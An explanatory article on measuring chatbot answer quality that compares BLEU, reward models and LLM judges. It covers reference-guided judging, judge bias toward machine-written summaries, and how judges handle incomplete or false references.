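*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers from the Chatbot Arena votes that Zheng and colleagues had released. In every pair, a Chatbot Arena visitor had picked a winner. Five language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the same questions to provide references. The answer with the higher BLEU score counted as the winner under BLEU.

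| Method | Human votes matched |
|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU with five references | 74.2% |
| Smaller reward model (8 billion parameters) | 76.7% |
| Larger reward model (27 billion parameters) | 77.6% |

A reward model is a language model trained on human preferences to give any answer a single number. Unlike a prompted GPT-4 judge, it needs no written criteria and gives no explanation. The study doesn't compare BLEU with GPT-4 directly. GPT-4's 87% agreement with visitors in 2023 isn't comparable with BLEU's either, because it leaves out ties and conflicts, while BLEU had to pick a winner every time.

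The paper's introduction gives the larger reward model's figure as 75.6% instead of 77.6%. The 77.6% is probably right, since it appears in the detailed results next to the smaller model's figure, but this can't be confirmed from the text. BLEU's figure is only slightly lower than either one.

These totals show how little a small overall lead says about a single disagreement. When BLEU and the reward model pick different answers, exactly one of them matches the vote. If they differ on a share *d* of the pairs, the reward model is right in this share of the disagreements:

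½ + (77.6% − 74.2%) / 2*d*

If they differ on 30% of the pairs, the reward model is right in 56% of those cases. If they differ on 15%, it is right in 61%. With the lower figure of 75.6%, the 56% would fall to 52%, barely better than chance.

### Good references, of the right length

BLEU did this well because strong models wrote the references. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU matched more than 72% of the votes. With one from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model, it matched 60.9%, which is worse than always picking the longer answer. Much of the knowledge behind BLEU's scores therefore comes from the model that wrote the reference. If that model gets a date wrong, BLEU gives higher scores to answers that repeat the mistake.

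In one example, a user asked for the world's population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The reference had a heading for each language and gave the figure as 6.1 billion. The answer with the same headings and figure had a BLEU score of 0.18, and the other scored 0.10. BLEU doesn't check whether a figure is correct, but matching a correct figure in the reference can raise an answer's score.

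A strong model can still write an unsuitable reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references were about 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. With Gemini's references, BLEU agreed with only 69.5% of the votes. Across the reference models, agreement tended to be lower when the difference in length was larger (correlation −0.78). Chang and colleagues suspect that the extra text adds so many unmatched word sequences that they hide the useful matches.

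BLEU's brevity penalty probably contributes. Suppose one answer has 200 words, another has 240, and the same share of their word sequences occurs in the reference. The penalty then decides the comparison:

| Reference length | Penalty, 200-word answer | Penalty, 240-word answer | Advantage of the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 words | 0.55 | 0.72 | 1.3 times |
| 900 words | 0.030 | 0.064 | 2.1 times |

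With the 900-word reference, the shorter answer needs more than twice the precision to win, so BLEU comes close to picking the longer one every time. Using several references helps because one of them is more likely to be close to the answer in length. But when Chang and colleagues tested the brevity penalty and precision separately, neither matched human judgments as well as the two combined.

BLEU did badly on maths and reasoning questions in a larger sample of about 18,000 pairs. If one answer gives *x* = 1/2 and another gives *x* = 0.5, BLEU treats them as different words. It also gives full credit for every matching step before a wrong final number. The way the software splits equations into words may make this worse. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. The writing result is surprising because two good pieces can differ so much.

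### Combining BLEU with a reward model

Using both measures worked better than using either one alone, even with a single Claude reference. BLEU scores and reward scores have different scales, so Chang and colleagues first expressed each as a number of standard deviations above or below its average, then took the mean of the two. When X and Y answer the same question, X's lead is

combined lead = ½ × (BLEU lead / BLEU's standard deviation + reward lead / reward's standard deviation)

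Suppose X leads by 0.08 on BLEU, where the standard deviation is 0.10, and trails by 1 point on the reward model, where the standard deviation is 5. In standard deviations, X leads by 0.8 on BLEU and trails by 0.2 on the reward model. Its combined lead is ½ × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3, so X wins. Averaging this way lets a clear preference on one measure outweigh a slight preference on the other, which makes sense only if clear preferences are more often right.

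Chang and colleagues think the combination helps because the two measures capture different aspects of an answer. Combining them would also help if they captured the same aspects but had different random errors. They didn't try combining BLEU with a prompted judge, though the same calculation would work with a judge's scores from 1 to 10.

Training is a harsher test of a metric, because the model can learn to exploit any flaw. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, once with BLEU as the reward and once with the smaller reward model. GPT-4.1-mini, prompted as a judge, scored the answers on four chatbot benchmarks. The average rose from 34.3 before training to 44.6 with BLEU and 45.9 with the reward model. Adding the reward model to BLEU brought no further gain in a smaller training run, where the combination averaged 43.9 and BLEU alone averaged 45.3.

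The human check on this result is weaker than it first appears because it counts ties in favour of the BLEU-trained model. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the other model's in 67.5% of cases, and the second did so in 52.5%. The second annotator therefore preferred the other model's answer in 47.5% of cases. If a fifth of the pairs were ties, that annotator would have preferred the BLEU-trained model's answer in only 32.5%.

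### When the judge may be biased

The judges themselves look suspect when they compare summaries of news articles. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 94,000 verdicts from nine small judges, including GPT-4o mini and open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Each judge read a text and two summaries of it, one by a person and one by a language model, and picked the better summary. All the human summaries had 95 to 105 words, and the prompt asked the models for about 100, so length shouldn't explain much of the judges' choices. A verdict counted only if the judge picked the same summary whichever came first.

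Fang and colleagues measured each machine summary's overlap with the human summary by averaging two BLEU and two ROUGE scores. The judges rarely chose the human summary, whatever the overlap. Every judge except the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, preferred the machine summary more often when it overlapped less with the human one.

ROUGE gives the human summary a perfect score here because that summary is the reference. Any judge that picks the machine summary therefore disagrees with ROUGE, but ROUGE can't show that the human summary is better. The judges' preferences are still suspicious, because they extended even to summaries by Gemma 3 1B, and it is hard to believe that such a small model almost never writes a worse summary than a person. A shared bias toward the style of machine-written text would explain both these preferences and the disagreement with ROUGE.

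The machine summaries may also have been better than the reference summaries, which are often poor for news. A summary that overlaps little with its reference might have picked out more important facts.

Another explanation for the trend with overlap is that order decides more of the verdicts when two summaries are alike, and Fang and colleagues counted those verdicts as ties. The machine summary then wins less often even if the judge's preferences haven't changed. Ordinary machine summaries never scored above 0.55 on the overlap scale, so to get higher scores the researchers had models rephrase the human summary while keeping its long phrases. Many of the high-overlap pairs therefore had nearly the same content, which gave a judge little reason to prefer either summary.

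The study can't show which summary in each pair was better, because it had only one human-written summary per article and no human ratings of the pairs. Human readers could settle this by comparing a few hundred of the same pairs blind. If they also preferred the machine summaries, the judges would be right.

### Giving the judge a reference

In reference-guided judging, the judge gets a reference answer, as BLEU does, but compares meaning instead of counting shared words. It can accept 0.5 where the reference has 1/2, and reject a solution that matches the reference in every step except the last.

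Zheng and colleagues tried this in 2023 because GPT-4 was bad at judging maths it could do itself, such as adding up the price of ten books in the earlier example. Their test used ten maths questions and showed GPT-4 the answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B in both orders, making 20 cases. GPT-4 failed a case if it called a wrong answer correct.

| Prompt | Failures |
|---|---|
| The usual pairwise prompt | 14 of 20 |
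| Solve the problem first, then judge | 6 of 20 |
| Compare the answers with GPT-4's own separate solution | 3 of 20 |

The second and third prompts both rely on GPT-4's own solution, but only the second shows GPT-4 the two assistants' answers before it writes that solution. One question asked how many integers satisfy |*x* + 5| < 10. One assistant correctly answered 19 without showing any working, while the other gave a longer solution that contained a mistake. GPT-4 made the same mistake in its own solution.

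The third method prevents this with two separate calls. The first contains only the question, and GPT-4 writes a solution. The second contains the question, that solution labelled as the reference answer, and both assistants' answers, with an instruction to compare each answer with the reference and correct any mistakes. This adds few calls because all the comparisons for a question can share one reference. With ten chatbots and 80 questions, it adds 80 calls to the original 3,600, though every comparison prompt gets longer.

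The drop from 14 failures to 3 is large. The difference between 6 and 3 is much less certain, because each question appears twice and three cases may come from only two questions.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

The method needs no answer key, but it makes the verdict depend on the judge's own ability. Suppose a judge answers a share *g* of the questions correctly and approves another model's answer only if it matches its own. If the other model is right on a share *a* of the questions, the two models' mistakes are independent, and they never make the same mistake, then the judge's verdict is correct in this share of cases:

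*g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *a*)

| Judge's own accuracy | Other model's accuracy | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 50% | 90% | 55% |

In the last row, a judge that approved everything would be right 90% of the time. The method is therefore a poor choice when a weak judge has to grade a stronger model.

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 11 judges graded better when they used their own answers as the reference. On MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, judges that reasoned step by step without a reference approved too many answers, by 11 to 22 percentage points. Using their own answers worked better only for judges that answered more than half the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets, and they warn that a judge that gets a question wrong may reject a correct answer.

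A reference from a stronger model can help a weak judge. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), GPT-4o wrote the references for 11 judges on five datasets, and the smaller judges improved the most. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, human-edited references also helped every frontier judge tested.

### One right answer or many

A reference answer helps most when the question has one right answer. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), Badshah and Sajjad gave three judge models the official answers to 300 questions and compared their verdicts with those of three people. On trivia questions, Llama-3.1-70B's verdicts on GPT-3.5's answers matched the human majority almost perfectly (κ = 0.93). The judge models did worse on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. There the people accepted 55% of Llama's answers, while the majority of the judge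 models accepted 48%.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with newer judges and much longer texts. When judges checked the final answer of a long analysis, a reference raised their average accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7%. Across all the tasks with references, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 58.7%, and answer checking accounts for about three-quarters of that gain. Some judges did worse with a reference on other tasks. For example, GPT-5.2's accuracy in comparing the content of scientific surveys fell from 32.9% to 22.8%.

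*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of harm. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on finding errors in news summaries and in answers to factual questions, and varied what else the model could see. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it does not flag. Guessing would score 50%.

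| Extra material for the judge | News summaries | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 64.5% |
| The source (news article or background facts) | 76.9% | 85.2% |
| A correct reference | 55.2% | 91.9% |
| The source and the reference | 61.8% | 90.3% |

Giving the judge a correct reference summary along with the news article made its judgments of summaries worse. It wrongly flagged 31% of the sound sentences with the article alone and 70% with both. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated facts as unsupported if the reference summary didn't mention them, even when the article did. ROUGE has the same weakness, so the reference made the judge behave more like an overlap metric. Repeated runs gave nearly the same figures, but they all used the same judge and collection of summaries.

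Part of the reference's advantage on factual questions is automatic, because correct answers to these questions repeat the reference. But the judge also identified slightly more of the false answers when given the reference (88.2%) than when given the background facts (85.0%).

### Incomplete and wrong references

Even a factual question can have a correct answer that the reference leaves out. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), reference-based judging of 624 answers wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. On 26 answers that the reference-based labels marked wrong but people judged correct, judges given only the references averaged about 0.3 out of 1, while judges given retrieved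 facts averaged 0.65 to 0.78.

A reference can also be false or out of date. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answers to factual questions with wrong ones, such as another person's name. They told 13 judges to grade answers by the reference and measured how often the judges did so. The table shows results for three of the judges on SciQ, a set of science questions, where the false reference was a random answer of the same type.

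| Judge | Followed a true reference | Followed a false reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B with thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Lee and colleagues count GPT-4o's behaviour as a failure, and for some uses it is. If a company's prices or a country's prime minister has changed since the judge was trained, the judge has to grade by the new reference. The judges followed a false reference almost as well as a true one when it agreed with their own answer, so they were evidently able to grade against a reference. Step-by-step reasoning, worked examples and more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem.

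But a judge that follows a false reference accepts false answers and rejects true ones. Checked against the facts, GPT-5's verdicts in the last column were right only about 5% of the time, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 follows the reference more closely, which makes it the better judge only when the reference is right. Someone has to check the references whichever judge a developer uses, and a sensible place to start is with questions on which several good chatbots contradict the reference.

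### Choosing a measure for the task

| Task | Measure to start with | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Maths with a single final result | A program that compares the result with an answer key | It misses equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5 |
| Factual questions with free wording | A judge with a verified reference | The reference leaves out a correct answer |
| Summaries | A judge that sees the article but no reference summary | The judge prefers machine-written style |
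| Open-ended chatbot questions | Pairwise comparison in both orders | The judge rewards style or length |
| Very large numbers of answers, as in training | BLEU with several references from strong models, except for maths | The references' mistakes spread |
| Human writing against machine writing | Blind human readers | Cost |

A program is the first choice for checking maths answers because persuasive wording can't make it accept a wrong result. Kumar and colleagues found that comparison with an answer key was more precise than any of their judges. The case for using BLEU in training depends on its speed. In Chang and colleagues' test, a fast version of BLEU took 0.0008 seconds per answer, while the smaller reward model took 0.039 seconds, about 50 times as long.

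A developer who has both a judge and an overlap metric can find out with little effort which one to trust. People need to review only the pairs on which the two disagree, because on the other pairs both are right or both are wrong. If people side with the judge on 70 of 100 of these pairs, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the judge is clearly ahead. The developer should repeat the check after changing the references or the judge, since either change can reverse the result.
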